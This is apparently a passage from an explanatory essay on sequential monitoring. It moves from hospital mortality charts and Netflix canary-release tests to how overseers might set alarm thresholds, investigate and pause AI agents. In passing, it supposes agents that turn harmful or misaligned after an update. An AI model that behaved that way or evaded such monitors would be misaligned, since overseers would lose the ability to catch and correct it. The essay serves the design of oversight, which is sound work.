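| CUSUM | 57 | yes | 11% |
| CRAM chart | 104, for a fall in deaths | no | 25% |

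The CRAM chart compares the number of deaths with the number expected and looks for changes within the hospital's own record. The other tests compare that record with a fixed standard, so the two kinds can disagree without either being wrong. By the end, the death rate was high compared with 15%, but it had also been high in the programme's early years, so it had not clearly worsened.

The SPRT signalled in 1990, ten years before the suspension. Later operations went somewhat better, but about 19% of the patients from 1991 onwards still died within 30 days. It is hard to say whether the hospital should have acted in 1990, because the national average was uncertain and data on each patient's risk were available only from 1995. The paper cautions that a high death rate doesn't necessarily mean poor care.

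The paper's average of 29 operations for the CUSUM to detect a rise in the death rate from 15% to 20% is probably wrong. The chart raises an alarm when deaths exceed the number expected at a 17.5% rate by 9.4. At a true rate of 20%, this excess grows by only 2.5 deaths per 100 operations, so detection would take roughly 300 operations. Even a good sequential test can be very slow to detect a small increase in risk.

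Poloniecki and colleagues also point out that nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate if people choose a test after seeing bad results. If the hospital had picked whichever of the seven tests supported its fears, the 5% or 11% in the table would have meant little. This is a reason for an overseer to write down the monitor's threshold before the agent starts work. A staff member who notices five flags in a row and then looks for a test to confirm the suspicion has an unknown chance of raising a false alarm.

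### Canary releases

Software companies use sequential tests in a setting where stopping loses very little. In a canary release, a company gives a new version of its software to a small, randomly chosen group of users while a control group keeps the old one. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes the usual rule for a streaming service, which is to halt the release and go back to the old version if the new one performs worse, for instance by producing more errors.

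*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix monitors new software releases. Netflix previously used tests designed for a single look at the data, but developers checked them repeatedly to catch faults early. The resulting false alarms sent developers looking for faults that didn't exist and risked eroding trust in the system. The new tests remain valid under continuous checking. They also compare whole distributions instead of averages, because the average wait for a video can look normal even when a few users wait very long.

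In one case, the new version increased the delay before videos started, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. In another, a fault prevented some devices from playing videos, and the test detected it after about 11 seconds. The previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Lindon and colleagues chose both cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often the system misses a fault.

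The control group uses the service at the same time and under the same conditions as the treatment group, so a network failure affects both equally. The doctors' monitors had no randomly assigned group of patients for comparison, so they couldn't remove the care-home effect. An overseer could randomly assign tasks to the current agent and an earlier version, then compare their flag rates. This would reveal harm that came with an update, but not misalignment that both versions share or a fault in a prompt that both use.

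The Netflix tests can also end without finding a fault. Developers set a tolerance, and the test accepts the new version once any difference is very probably smaller than the tolerance. An overseer could clear an agent the same way, but would have to choose a tolerance small enough that an agent within it couldn't do serious harm.

A single release may involve hundreds of measurements, so multiple testing matters here too. In 2026, Lindon recommended methods based on e-processes that limit the false discovery rate even when the measurements depend on one another. He also said that catching a failure is "only half the problem", because engineers still have to find its cause. Netflix can look for the cause after withdrawing the new version, when no more users are at risk.

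### Investigating before stopping

Alarms about doctors and hospitals needed investigation because most had innocent causes and a false accusation would have done serious damage. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend treating an alarm as a "screening tool" that starts a cautious inquiry in several stages. Some monitors for AI agents already work this way. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor that runs CUSUM alarms, which need little computation, on an agent's behavior and uses a language model as a judge only when a case needs a closer look.

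The running example, with ρ again at 1 in 10,000, shows roughly when the extra stage is worthwhile. An overseer who shuts agents down on the CUSUM alone should wait until it reaches 8.66 nats, which takes about 201 tasks after a change. If the overseer instead investigates at 4.55 nats, the alarm comes after about 102 tasks. An investigation that always finds the right answer and has no drawback except the delay would be better if it took fewer than about 120 tasks. Beyond that, the harm done during the investigation would outweigh the benefit of the earlier alarm and the avoided mistakes.

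An overseer who can pause the agent during the investigation avoids that harm but loses the agent's work. In this example, pausing and investigating is better than waiting for stronger evidence if each investigation loses less than about 50 units. An aligned agent would trigger about one unnecessary investigation every 6,500 tasks, so 30,000 agents that each do 100 tasks a day would produce about 460 false alarms daily. If investigators could handle only a few dozen a day, the queue would add to the delay, and the overseer would have to raise the alarm level or leave agents paused for longer.
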